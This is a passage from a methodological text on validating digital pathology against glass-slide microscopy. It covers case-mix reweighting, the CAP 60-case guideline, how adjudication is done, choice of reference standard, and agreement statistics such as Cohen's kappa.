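Once investigators know the concordance in each stratum, they can recalculate the overall figure using each stratum's share of the workload instead of its share of the study. This reweighting reduces precision less than one might expect.

Take 200 cases from a laboratory with the 95/4/1 workload, and suppose the planning concordances above are true. A consecutive sample would contain about 190 routine cases, eight moderate and two difficult. The standard error of the overall concordance, a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, would be about 1.1 percentage points. Now suppose the laboratory reads 100 routine, 50 moderate and 50 difficult cases and weights the results back. The standard error is the square root of the sum, over the strata, of

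share² × concordance × (1 − concordance) ÷ number of cases,

which again comes to about 1.1 points. The laboratory knows the overall figure just as well, and it has 50 difficult cases to learn from instead of two. The trade works because routine cases so rarely disagree that 100 of them pin down their rate fairly well.

Reweighting works only if the laboratory knows each stratum's share of its workload, which it can usually count from its own records, and if the cases in each stratum are typical of that stratum. If a colleague supplies the most baffling melanocytic lesions he can remember, the difficult stratum will be harder than the difficult cases in routine work, and reweighting cannot correct for that. Drawing cases at random within each stratum avoids this problem.

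### Breast biopsies at 75% and 92%

The best-known enriched set in pathology comes from *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015). The investigators drew 240 biopsies at random within strata from 19,498 in New Hampshire and Vermont, deliberately including a much higher proportion of atypia and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) than a clinic would see. Each of 115 practising pathologists read 60 of the cases on glass, one slide per case, and the investigators compared the 6,900 diagnoses with the consensus of three experts.

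| Consensus diagnosis | Share of cases | Pathologists who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 30% | 87% |
| Atypia | 30% | 48% |
| DCIS | 30% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 10% | 96% |

The weighted sum is 26.1 + 14.4 + 25.2 + 9.6 = 75.3%, the overall agreement that the investigators reported. *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, reports that the investigators cautioned against concluding from this figure that a quarter of breast biopsy diagnoses are wrong. They had chosen relatively difficult specimens, which may have inflated the error rate. The experts also found the specimens difficult, and before discussion all three gave the same diagnosis for only 75% of the cases.

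In 2016 the group reweighted the pathologists' original readings to match the mix of diagnoses among US women in their fifties who have a breast biopsy. This alone raised estimated agreement from 75.3% to 92.3%, with 4.6% of biopsies overcalled (given too serious a diagnosis) and 3.2% undercalled.

The rates in the table can't produce 92.3% by themselves. Nearly a quarter of US breast biopsies show invasive cancer. Even if 25% of cases were invasive and all the rest were benign without atypia, the weighted sum would be only (0.25 × 96) + (0.75 × 87) = 89.3%. The reweighting must have allowed for differences within the four groups, which broad strata can hide. The benign group was likely enriched with harder cases, since the design called for twice as many benign biopsies with overgrowth of cells as without it, and those with overgrowth are probably harder to tell from atypia.

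Reweighting improved the overall figure but made atypia diagnoses look less reliable. In the test set, pathologists recognised 48% of atypia cases. The group estimated that in practice the experts would confirm only about 38% of the atypia diagnoses that pathologists make. Benign biopsies far outnumber true atypia in a clinic, so overcalling even a small share of them produces many false atypia diagnoses. The 38% is what matters to a patient diagnosed with atypia, and she can learn very little about it from an overall concordance of 92%.

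### The same slides on a screen

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2017), in *A Randomized Study Comparing Digital Imaging to Traditional Glass Slide Microscopy*, used the same 240 biopsies to compare glass slides with digital images. They randomly assigned pathologists to glass or digital, and 115 finished the glass readings and 93 the digital ones. The table also gives their estimate of how often the experts would confirm each diagnosis in ordinary practice.

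| Diagnosis | Agreed with consensus: glass | Screen | Confirmed in practice: glass | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 82% | 97% | 96% |
| Atypia | 48% | 43% | 38% | 28% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% | 70% | 57% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 93% | 98% | 97% |

Pathologists' concordance was three to five percentage points lower on screen than on glass in every category, so any mixture of the four categories would also show a gap of three to five points. Concordance itself can change by 17 points with the case mix, as it did after the 2016 reweighting, while the difference between glass and screen hardly changes. This is a good reason to report the difference as well as the concordance for each. But the difference is stable only if it is similar in every category. If reading on screen lowered concordance only for atypia, the gap would be much larger in a study set enriched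 with atypia than in a clinic.

The drop in confidence in a DCIS diagnosis, from 70% to 57%, looks more serious than the five-point gap, but the trial may overstate what a laboratory would lose today. Pathologists used their own computers with a custom-built viewer, and about half had never used digital slides professionally. The experts had also set the reference diagnoses on glass, and the gap narrowed to two or three points when the investigators used the experts' digital consensus instead.

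After at least nine months, 172 of the pathologists read the same cases again without being told that they were repeats. Their two diagnoses matched in 79% of cases when both readings were on glass, 77% when the format changed, and 73% when both were on screen. The repeat readings in the same format provide the control that most validations lack. A laboratory that validated with this enriched set would reach about 77%, 18 points below the fixed 95% target in the CAP guideline, even though the change of format accounted for only about two of those points.

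### Cases that drop out and groups that disappear

Investigators can also change the mix after the readings by removing cases from the analysis. In the cytology validation, two pathologists read each of the 88 cases on screen. In 23 cases, at least one of them disagreed with the original glass diagnosis or deferred, and they reviewed those cases under the microscope. For 15 of the 23, the glass diagnoses didn't agree with one another either. The investigators left these 15 out of the main calculation, reasoning that a case without a settled glass diagnosis is a poor test of reading on screen. With those cases excluded, concordance was 95.1% (136 of 143 comparisons).

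Only the cases with a problem on screen were re-examined under the microscope. The pathologists might also have disagreed on glass about some of the other 65, but nobody checked. The rule could therefore remove cases with a digital mismatch but never a case in which both digital readings had matched. Of the 29 excluded comparisons, 18 (62%) matched. Including them lowers concordance to 154 of 172 (89.5%), and the investigators judged ten of the 11 restored mismatches clinically significant. Counting the four deferrals as failures too lowers it to 154 of 176 (87.5%).

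The investigators deserve credit for publishing the figures with and without the exclusions, so readers can choose between them. The design would have been sounder if the pathologists had reviewed all 88 cases on glass, or if the investigators had decided which cases were too ambiguous before anyone opened a scan.

A good average can also hide poor agreement in one group of cases. In a validation with 499 skin cases, pathologists' glass and digital diagnoses matched 94% of the time on average, and digital reading passed the test of being no worse than glass. It did not pass for melanocytic lesions (moles, melanomas and the growths between them) taken alone. The screen may not have been worse for these lesions, because a subgroup has fewer cases and a less certain result. But the group is large and dangerous enough that it should be assessed separately. Onega, Barnhill and colleagues, in *Accuracy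 of Digital Pathologic Analysis vs Traditional Microscopy*, put melanocytic lesions at about one in four skin biopsies and say that digital reading needs checking for them before clinical use.

An overall concordance figure can hide lower concordance in one type of case, and it changes with the case mix. In an invented example, concordance is 85% for melanocytic lesions and 97% for other skin cases. If melanocytic lesions made up a quarter of the set, overall concordance would be (0.75 × 97) + (0.25 × 85) = 94%, but if they made up only 10%, it would be 95.8%.

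### Where 60 cases and 95% come from

The CAP guideline's minimum of 60 cases applies to each use of the system, such as ordinary stained sections or frozen sections. A laboratory should add 20 cases for an additional application, such as antibody stains, if the 60 didn't cover it. Evans and colleagues drew the 60-case minimum and the 95% figure from 33 published studies, which ranged from 40 to 8,069 cases.

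The panel's 95% benchmark is an average from 33 published studies, whose mean concordance, weighted by size, was 95.2% and whose median was 95.0%. About half of those studies would therefore have fallen short of it. Some of the studies reported only major differences, which averaged 4.2% in seven studies, and others reported minor ones. A laboratory that counts only major differences will find 95% much easier to reach.

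For the number of cases, the panel grouped the studies by size.

| Average number of cases | Mean concordance |
|---|---|
| 41 | 85% |
| 64 | 93% |
| 231 | 93% |
| 767 | 93% |

Concordance neither rose nor fell once studies had more than about 60 cases, so the panel saw no reason to ask for more. But the average shouldn't be expected to change with the number of cases. A fair coin will land heads 50% of the time on average whether it is tossed 60 times or 750, yet 60 tosses are too few to reliably detect a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A bigger sample brings each study's result closer to the true value, so the useful evidence would be how widely results scatter at each sample size, which the group averages don't show.

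The 85% average for small studies also doesn't show that fewer than 60 cases are too few. It comes from only two studies, at 82.8% and 86.7%. A small sample makes a result less certain but doesn't tend to lower it, and chance alone would rarely reduce concordance from 93% to 85% across about 80 cases. Harder cases, less practised readers or stricter scoring are more likely explanations. The panel called for more studies with fewer than 60 cases to refine the minimum, but these would probably not help much if investigators again compared only the averages.

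Some people who commented on the draft guideline thought 60 cases were too few to cover the complexity of clinical work, while others thought 60 were impractically many. The panel replied that the number is not rigid, that no laboratory can test every conceivable diagnosis, and that validation should give pathologists enough experience to trust the system and find its risks. The Royal College of Pathologists does not specify a number of cases.

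Sixty cases are quite good for finding frequent faults. If a fault spoils one case in 20, the chance of meeting it at least once in 60 cases is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This helps only if someone looks into every mismatch, and Evans and colleagues say that laboratories need to reconcile all of them. If concordance falls below 95%, they want the laboratory to ask which kinds of case caused trouble, whether one or two pathologists account for most of the mismatches, and whether better slides or scans would help. The laboratory can then read more cases of the kind that caused trouble and, if the trouble persists, routinely read them on glass.

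Some researchers treat the figure as a pass mark, although the panel meant it only as a prompt to investigate. In *iForensic, multicentric validation of digital whole slide images*, Pigaiani, Oliva and colleagues (2025) had six forensic pathologists read 100 slides on glass and then on screen. Each pathologist gave the same diagnosis both times for between 95 and 100 slides, and the average was 97.8%. The investigators noted that this was above the guideline's threshold and declared their system validated. Their set was probably easy. Each case was a single slide, nine of the slides showed nothing abnormal, and many of the others showed bleeding or narrowed arteries. For several of the special stains, the "diagnosis" was just how strongly the tissue had stained. The result may well be good news for forensic work of that kind, but a cancer laboratory can't rely on it.

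### What 60 cases can and cannot detect

Suppose a laboratory tests 60 cases and the diagnoses match in 57, or 95%. The observed discordance is 5%, but the true rate, which the laboratory would find if it could test an unlimited number of similar cases, may be quite different. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result. If the true rate were at the lower limit, three or more mismatches in 60 would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Here the interval runs from about 1% to 14%, so the system may disagree with the microscope anywhere from once in 100 cases to once in seven.

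The chance of reaching 95% can be calculated the same way. If each case has a probability *p* of a mismatch, the probability of exactly *k* mismatches in 60 cases is

C(60, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of 60. A laboratory reaches 95% if it has no more than three mismatches. For a system with a true discordance of 10%, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three mismatches are 0.2%, 1.2%, 3.9% and 8.4%, which add up to about 14%. So one such system in seven would reach the mark by luck. For a system with a true discordance of 5%, the four probabilities add up to about 65%, and the other 35% of the time it falls short although its true concordance is exactly 95%.

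More cases solve some of these problems but not all.

| | 60 cases | 200 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for discordance if 5% of cases mismatch | 1.0% to 13.9% | 2.4% to 9.0% | 3.3% to 7.3% |
| Chance that a system with 10% true discordance reaches 95% | 14% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| Chance that a system with 5% true discordance falls short of 95% | 35% | 42% | 45% |
| Chance that a diagnosis found in 1% of cases is absent | 55% | 13% | 0.7% |

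With 200 cases, a system with 10% discordance almost never passes. But a system whose true concordance is exactly at the 95% pass mark fails more often as the study grows, with its chance of failing approaching 50%. Adding cases does not fix a pass mark set at the level an average system achieves. A laboratory that wants good systems to pass has to set the mark below the performance it expects, by a margin it can justify, as non-inferiority studies do.

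These figures assume that each case contributes one independent comparison. If four pathologists read the same 60 cases, the laboratory doesn't have 240 independent comparisons, because several of them tend to make errors on the same hard cases.

*Diagnostic concordance of remote WSI-based thyroid cytology compared to conventional cytological diagnosis* (Şahin, Yalçin and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme example of a small study, with 13 thyroid cases. It compared one pathologist's glass diagnoses with those two others made on screen, and each digital reader matched the glass diagnosis in nine cases (69.2%). The exact confidence interval for nine out of 13 runs from 39% to 91%, so the true agreement rate could be that of a useless system or a decent one.

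The investigators chose the 13 cases to include benign, malignant and uncertain ones, and the result depended heavily on that mix. One digital reader agreed with the glass-slide diagnosis on all nine clearly benign or malignant cases and on none of the four uncertain ones. At the same rates, that reader would have scored 90% on a set with one uncertain case in ten. The other digital reader agreed on seven of the nine clear cases and two of the four uncertain ones, so the pattern also differs between readers. Because nobody read the cases both on glass and on screen, the effect of the screen can't be separated from differences between readers.

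Şahin and colleagues also report that no reader confused a clearly benign case with a clearly malignant one. But with only nine cases, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 34%. They reasonably call the study a pilot and ask for larger ones, but they also describe their approach as aligned with CAP's recommendations. CAP asks for 60 cases and the same reader for both methods, and its guideline doesn't cover cytology.

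### Choosing a number

How many cases a laboratory needs depends on what it wants to find out. To estimate concordance to within a chosen distance *d* of the truth, 95% of the time, it needs roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *c* × (1 − *c*) ÷ *d*²

cases, where *c* is the concordance it expects. With an expected 95%, an estimate good to within five percentage points takes about 73 cases, one within three points takes about 203, and one within two points takes about 456. Snead and colleagues planned in this way. They chose 600 cases for each of breast, gut and skin, with four readers per case, to get within about 2.2 points at an assumed concordance of 90%. Testing whether the screen is worse than glass by more than an agreed amount needs a different calculation.

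Adding more consecutive cases is an inefficient way to cover rare diagnoses. It takes 299 consecutive cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a diagnosis found in 1% of them, and one example provides very little information. Suppose that pathologists miss *Helicobacter* on the screen in one infected biopsy out of five. If a set contains two infected biopsies, the chance of seeing at least one miss is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If the laboratory deliberately includes ten, the chance is 89%. Evans and colleagues think it prudent to run a separate validation for biopsies that need very high magnification, such as stomach biopsies with *Helicobacter*, if the first validation contained none.

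A network of hospitals may need more than one set of cases. The guideline lets laboratories judge whether their sites differ enough in case mix, use or slide quality to warrant separate validations, and recommends separate ones for scanners from different manufacturers with different viewing software. Sixty cases from the hospital with the best-stained slides provide little evidence about how digital reading will perform at the others.

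The laboratory also has to decide what counts as a case, which could be everything taken from one patient in one procedure or a single slide from it. Evans and colleagues leave this open as long as pathologists can assess the system thoroughly, and they note that even the Philips trial of 1,992 cases didn't use every part and slide. The choice affects both the workload and how much searching the reader has to do. The breast cases in Leeds averaged more than 20 slides each, and a pathologist had to find the small tumour among them. With one preselected slide per case, someone has already done most of the searching, and a reader who tends to skip areas on the screen has far fewer chances to do so.

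## Deciding whether two diagnoses disagree, and which is right

After the readings, someone has to compare each pair of reports and decide whether they differ. This step, called adjudication, is easy when the two diagnoses are "normal colon" and "adenocarcinoma". It is harder when a pathologist has written "atypical ductal hyperplasia, carcinoma in situ not excluded" from the glass slide and "low-grade carcinoma in situ" from the screen. The pathologist may have held almost the same opinion both times and worded it differently, but the second report could lead to surgery.

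### From two reports to a verdict

In the British trial by Snead and colleagues, a research team compared all the reports on each case and picked out the differences. Three pathologists who hadn't read any of the cases then decided whether each difference would have changed the patient's management, asking a clinician when they were unsure. Neither group knew which reports were based on digital slides, who had written them or at which hospital.

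Neither group saw the slides. An adjudicator who looks at the slide forms an opinion and may judge the report closer to that opinion more leniently. Without the slide, the adjudicator can only judge whether the two reports would lead to different treatment.

Blinding matters because an adjudicator who distrusts screens might call a difference major when the digital report is milder and minor when the glass report is milder. A report's wording can reveal how the slide was read, as when a pathologist writes "slightly out of focus" or "would like to see the glass". A laboratory should have someone remove such remarks before adjudication and present the two reports in random order.

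Standard forms make reports easier to compare. The British pathologists used them for screening cases and cancer operations, and wrote free text where no form existed. But a form for a cancer operation has many items, such as tumour type, grade, stage and margins, and two reports can differ on any of them. If a pathologist repeats each of ten items 99% of the time, independently of the rest, the whole report will match only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Snead and colleagues counted a whole case as discordant if any part of it differed significantly. A laboratory that compares only the main diagnosis will get a higher concordance from the same readings.

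Adjudicators also disagree with each other. In a simple arrangement, two of them judge every pair of diagnoses separately and a third settles any disagreement. The laboratory should keep the original votes, because they show how far the result depends on who adjudicated.

### How the table moves the result

To keep their decisions consistent, the British adjudicators worked from a table for each specialty. Some of the entries are:

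| The two reports | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Colon: hyperplastic polyp / sessile serrated lesion | major |
| Breast cancer: grade 1 / grade 2 | minor |
| Breast cancer: grade 2 / grade 3 | depends on context |
| Breast cancer: grade 1 / grade 3 | major |
| Basal cell skin cancer: margin above / below 1 mm | minor |
| Squamous cell skin cancer: margin above / below 1 mm | major |
| Stomach: chronic gastritis / reactive gastritis | no difference |
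| Kidney, IgA nephropathy: standard score given / left out | major |

Most of these verdicts follow from how doctors treat the disease. The last one is odd because it counts as a major discordance a case where the pathologist recognises the same kidney disease both times but forgets to write down the score. Snead and colleagues acknowledge that opinions differ on what is clinically important, partly because local protocols differ.

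Their published counts show how much one entry in the table can change concordance (the calculation is not in their report). In the gut cases, 95 of 2,428 pairs of glass and digital readings had a major difference, so concordance was 96.1%. Of those differences, 21 were between a hyperplastic polyp and a sessile serrated lesion. If the table had classed these as minor, 74 major differences would have remained and concordance would have been 97.0%. In the breast cases, 375 of 2,432 pairs differed, and the adjudicators classed 162 of them as major. Breast concordance is therefore 93.3% if only major differences count and 84.6% if all do.

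A table can also favour one method. Bacteria are among the hardest things for pathologists to see on a screen, so classing a missed organism as minor would hide a weakness of the scanner. The British tables class a missed organism as major.

For this reason, investigators should write the table before they see any results. The British tables list "recurring differences", and the investigators say they repeated their earlier decision whenever a similar difference came up, so they probably settled some entries during the study. Since the adjudicators didn't know which report was digital, they could hardly have favoured digital reading this way, but they could have been lenient or strict with both methods.

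### Thirteen thousand verdicts in advance

Wack, Drogowski and colleagues (2016), in *A multisite validation of whole slide imaging for primary diagnosis*, tried to eliminate case-by-case adjudication. They expected a large trial for the FDA could produce more than 100,000 pairs to compare. They had also found in informal checks that adjudicators disagreed about what was significant even when the definitions were clear.

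The readers filled in checklists based on CAP's cancer protocols instead of writing free text. Because the answers were fixed, the investigators could list every possible pair before anyone read a case. A pathologist with 35 years of experience assigned a level of harm to each of about 13,000 pairs, consulting clinicians and other pathologists on the complicated ones. The pathologist rated biopsies and larger surgical specimens separately because their treatment differs. A difference was minor if the likely result was no harm, an unnecessary blood test or scan, or a delay in diagnosis of less than six months. It was major if the patient would probably have an unnecessary invasive test, a longer delay or something worse.

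They tried the system on 33 deliberately difficult cases at four American laboratories, with four pathologists at each. Readings differed from the original report in a major way 15 times out of 132 on the screen and 16 times out of 132 on glass. Major errors occurred in 12 cases, and in seven of those, pathologists made them with both methods. The investigators admit that 33 cases are far too few to show that the screen is as good as glass. They do show that pathologists can work with the checklists. (Omnyx, which made the digital system, paid for the study.)

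The main advantage of such a table is that anyone can change a verdict and rerun the analysis. If a critic thinks a particular pair of diagnoses should count as a major disagreement, the investigators can recalculate within minutes and see whether the conclusion still holds. A small laboratory could do much the same by listing its 20 most common differences and reporting its concordance under a strict and a lenient version of the list.

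The main disadvantage is that a single pathologist assigned the harm levels. Another pathologist might have assigned different ones, and any misjudgement affects every case in the same way. The checklists were also less detailed for benign and atypical diagnoses than for cancers, so they did not capture some differences between those diagnoses.

### Whose diagnosis counts as right

Adjudicators can establish that two diagnoses differ without knowing which is correct. To decide which is correct, investigators need a reference diagnosis, and each of the usual choices has its own bias.

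**The original report** costs nothing to use and may draw on extra stains, colleagues' opinions and discussion with the patient's doctors, but it can still be wrong. In one of Wack and colleagues' cases, the original diagnosis of a cervical biopsy was cervical intraepithelial neoplasia grade 2, a precancerous change. In five of the eight new readings, two on screen and three on glass, pathologists called the biopsy inflamed but benign. The investigators had to count these as major errors, although the original pathologist may have been wrong.

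The original report can also favour the microscope, because its author normally used one. If a feature is easier to overlook on glass, the report may have missed it, and a pathologist who spots it on the screen is marked wrong. Agreement will also be higher if the participants wrote the original reports themselves. Wack and colleagues suggest this as one reason pathologists in two earlier trials disagreed with the reference in under 2% of glass readings, compared with about 12% in theirs.

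An expert consensus protects against one expert's slip but not against a habit the experts share. Whether they read glass or scans also seems to matter, since the gap between glass and digital reading in Elmore and colleagues' breast trial was smaller when the reference was the digital consensus. It would be fairer to show the experts both the slide and the scan, along with any later biopsies and test results.

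**A consensus built from the study's own readings** makes agreement look too high, because each reading helps decide the answer it is scored against. Suppose three pathologists guess at random between two diagnoses. Each would match an independent answer 50% of the time. But if their majority view is the reference, a pathologist is marked wrong only when both colleagues choose the other diagnosis. That happens 25% of the time, so each pathologist appears to be right 75% of the time. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns against judging a new test by a procedure that includes the test's own result. The guidance covers tests with a positive or negative result, but the same reasoning applies to diagnoses.

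Snead and colleagues used a reference of this kind. Glass and digital readings contributed equally to it, four each per case, so the scoring should have inflated both methods' results about equally. But when the pathologists met to settle a disputed case, they reviewed the scans. If the scanner had blurred a few bacteria, they would have been hard to see at the meeting too, so any bias from this would favour digital reading.

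### Re-examining only the disagreements

To save time, investigators often ask experts to re-examine only the cases where the two methods disagreed. Suppose a pathologist reads 100 biopsies on glass and on screen, and the diagnoses match in 92. Experts re-examine the other eight and find that the glass diagnosis was right in five and the digital one in three. The investigators assume that all 92 matching diagnoses were correct, though the experts never checked them, and so credit the pathologist with 97 correct diagnoses on glass and 95 on screen.

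Now suppose the experts also re-examine the 92 and find four in which the pathologist made the same mistake both times.

| | Correct on glass | Correct on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Experts re-examine the 8 disagreements | 97 | 95 |
| Experts re-examine all 100 cases | 93 | 91 |

Statisticians call the shortcut *discrepant resolution*, and the FDA advises against using its results to calculate accuracy or agreement. In the agency's example, a new test and an older one agree in 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. The investigators then use a better test to settle the nine disagreements and correct the older test's results to match it, which raises apparent agreement to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong in seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed, and the new test was right in 212 of the 220 (96.4%). Agreement revised this way can never fall, because cases can move from "disagree" to "agree" but not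 back. According to the guidance, it would improve even if the investigators settled the disagreements by flipping a coin.

The shortcut does less damage to a comparison between methods. In the invented example, glass has two fewer errors than the screen in both rows, because a shared mistake counts equally against both. But re-examining only the disagreements exaggerates the relative difference. The pathologist seems to make 67% more errors on the screen (five against three), when the true figure is 29% (nine against seven). The FDA accepts that resolving disagreements can show which method is right more often, though not how much more often, and only if the deciding test is a reliable standard. A second look at the same glass by the same pathologists is far from a reliable standard.

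Investigators can remedy this with fairly little extra work by having a random sample of the agreements re-examined as well. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits this idea to Meier in 1998 and shows how to estimate accuracy and its uncertainty from such a sample. In the invented example, the experts could re-examine the eight disagreements and a random 23 of the 92 agreements. Each shared mistake they found would stand for four, because they checked one agreement in four. The estimate would be rough with so few cases, but the investigators would no longer be assuming that there were no shared mistakes. If the experts see both kinds of case mixed together, they also won't know which ones are in dispute.

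The British trial has a milder form of the same gap. Its pathologists accepted a diagnosis without further review when all eight readings agreed, so an error would go unnoticed only if all four pathologists made it twice. That is much less likely than one pathologist repeating a mistake, but it could happen with a lesion that closely resembles something else.

### What the disagreements are about

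Two reviews have collected the disagreements from many studies. The earlier one, *A Systematic Analysis of Discordant Diagnoses in Digital Pathology* (Williams, DaCosta and colleagues, 2017), covers 8,069 comparisons from 23 papers published between 2006 and 2015. The glass and digital diagnoses differed in 335 comparisons, or about 4%. The original investigators preferred the glass diagnosis in 286 of these and the digital one in 44, and reached no verdict in five.

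Three pathologists then rated how surprising each error was and how much it could have harmed the patient, without knowing which method had produced each diagnosis. They rated only 21 errors as surprising for any pathologist to make. About half of the disagreements were in areas where pathologists are known to differ, such as the choice between neighbouring tumour grades.

| Potential harm | Glass preferred | Digital preferred |
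|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 9 |
| Minimal or minor | 209 | 33 |
| Moderate or major | 26 | 2 |

The 28 errors in the bottom row are about one in every 290 comparisons. On screen, pathologists mistook a stomach cancer for acute gastritis, missed a melanoma that had spread to a lymph node, and diagnosed invasive cancer in benign breast tissue. On glass slides, they missed a rare tumour in an appendix and mistook a benign breast change for carcinoma in situ.

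About a third of the disagreements (108) concerned dysplasia, abnormal growth that can precede cancer, and most of these were in the cervix or upper gut. The original investigators preferred the glass diagnosis in 101 of the 108, and in 80 of those 101 the digital diagnosis was too mild. Many investigators blamed blurred nuclei, caused by poor focus or image compression. Williams and colleagues add that dysplasia often affects only a small area, which a pathologist may miss at low magnification and so never examine closely.

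Another 39 disagreements involved finding something small, and the glass diagnosis was judged correct in 32 of them. Pathologists reading on screen missed patches of inflammation, *Candida* and *Helicobacter*, and small metastases. But for small areas of invading tumour, glass and screen were each judged correct three times. Certain cells also looked different on screen, especially neutrophils and eosinophils, two kinds of white blood cell that pathologists use to recognise inflammation. Scanning may not preserve their colour or the way they bend light.

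These counts can't show how likely each diagnosis is to cause disagreement when read on screen, because many of the papers didn't report how many cases of each type they included. Dysplasia may account for a third of the disagreements partly because the investigators selected many dysplasia cases. Most of the studies also scanned slides at 20× magnification, whereas laboratories now often use 40×, as Snead and colleagues did.

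The second review, *Diagnostic concordance and discordance in digital pathology*, is the meta-analysis whose result Snead and colleagues used as their benchmark. It covers 25 studies published from 2013 to 2019, with 10,410 samples and 19,468 comparisons in total. All but two of the studies were single-centre, and 15 had 200 samples or fewer. Some of them are also in the first review, so the two reviews are not independent.

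The reviewers pooled 24 of the studies with a *random-effects* model, which assumes that each study has its own true concordance and estimates the average. When several pathologists had read every case in a study, the reviewers used the average number of agreements. The pooled concordance was 98.3% (95% confidence interval 97.4% to 98.9%) when only major differences counted and 92% when all differences did. The gap comes from differences that each study's investigators classed as minor by their own rules.

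A simple count gives a slightly lower figure. The studies contained 546 major discordances in 19,468 comparisons, or 2.8%, which leaves 97.2%. A random-effects average gives small studies more weight, which probably explains most of the difference. Individual studies ranged from 92.3% to 100%, a much wider spread than chance would produce. The reviewers report an I² of 90%, meaning that about 90% of the variation came from real differences between the studies. The narrow confidence interval therefore describes the average study, and a new laboratory's own concordance could fall outside it.

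Only 158 of the 546 major discordances were described in enough detail to classify. The problem diagnoses were familiar, including dysplasia, unusual moles, borderline breast lesions, amyloid (an abnormal protein deposit) and bacteria. In 68 disagreements over dysplasia or abnormal nuclei, the original investigators preferred the glass diagnosis in 48 and the digital one in 11, and left 9 unclear. Of the 48, the digital diagnosis was too mild in 30 and too severe in 18, a much more even split than in the earlier review.

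### Truth or habit

The glass-slide diagnosis was judged correct in 85% of the disagreements that Williams and colleagues collected, and in 26 of the 28 most harmful ones. Much of this result may come from how the studies were designed rather than from pathologists seeing better through a microscope.

The three blinded pathologists rated only surprise and harm. The judgement of which diagnosis was right came from the original papers, and many such studies use a glass diagnosis as the reference. If a study treats the original glass report as correct, every disagreement counts as a digital error, however good digital reading is. The excess of mild digital diagnoses could have a similar cause. If the dysplasia cases come from an archive of glass diagnoses, a pathologist who disagrees on the screen will often have to give a milder diagnosis, because there are more possible diagnoses below the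 original than above it.

The advantage of glass nearly disappears in a fairer test, where new glass readings and new digital readings are scored against the same reference. Wack and colleagues counted 16 major errors on glass and 15 on the screen. In the British trial, pathologists departed from the consensus about equally often with both methods. They missed *Helicobacter* six times on glass and seven on the screen. With both methods, they also mistook high-grade dysplasia for low-grade more often than the reverse, so the screen alone can't explain diagnoses that are too mild.

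The preference for glass is partly justified, because fine focus and polarised light, which an ordinary scan lacks, help with bacteria, crystals and amyloid. Snead and colleagues have "little doubt" that the microscope is better for *Helicobacter* and amyloid, even though their own counts were almost equal. They argue that a pathologist usually knows when the image isn't good enough and can ask for the slide. Their reference diagnoses also came partly from meetings where pathologists viewed scans, which may have hidden some failures of digital reading.

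A laboratory can resolve some disagreements without relying on either reading method. An antibody stain can show whether *Helicobacter* is present, and a Congo red stain can show whether amyloid is. Deeper cuts may show whether a tumour is invading. No such test exists for dysplasia grades, so experts who re-examine the slide are adding another opinion. The laboratory can at least hide from them which diagnosis was made on screen and let them examine both the slide and the scan before they choose.

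## Measuring agreement: percentages, kappa and repeated readings

After adjudication, investigators usually summarize the paired diagnoses as one number. The obvious choice is the percentage of pairs that match, which is easy to understand but doesn't show which diagnoses the mismatches involve. If the glass and digital diagnoses match in 95% of cases, the digital system may be good, or it may have missed every cancer in a study where cancers made up 5% of cases.

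### Three ways to reach 95%

In this invented example, three laboratories each read 1,000 biopsies on glass and on screen and call each one cancer or benign. Half the biopsies are cancers in the first laboratory and 3% are in the second. In the third, the pathologists see no cancer on the screen.

| | Half are cancers | 3% are cancers | Screen shows no cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer on both | 475 | 5 | 0 |
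| Cancer on glass only | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Cancer on screen only | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Benign on both | 475 | 945 | 950 |
| **Percent agreement** | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Positive agreement** | 95% | 17% | 0% |
| **Negative agreement** | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Call the four counts *a* (cancer on both), *b* (glass only), *c* (screen only) and *d* (benign on both), and their total *n*. Then

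percent agreement = (*a* + *d*) ÷ *n*

positive agreement = 2*a* ÷ (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

negative agreement = 2*d* ÷ (2*d* + *b* + *c*).

Positive agreement is the share of all cancer diagnoses, by either method, that the other method matched. Where 3% of biopsies were cancers, pathologists diagnosed 30 on glass and 30 on screen, for a total of 60 diagnoses. Only five biopsies were diagnosed as cancer by both methods, and they account for ten of the 60 diagnoses, or 17%. In *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990), Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein recommended reporting positive and negative agreement side by side, because a single figure hides poor agreement in the rarer category. The FDA's 2007 guidance uses a similar name, positive percent agreement, for a one-sided version, the share of positives by the older method that are also positive by the new one.

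### Correcting for chance

If 97% of biopsies are benign, two people who hand out diagnoses at random in those proportions will agree most of the time. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). His kappa is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To find *p*ₑ, multiply the two methods' shares of cancer diagnoses, multiply their shares of benign diagnoses, and add the two products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

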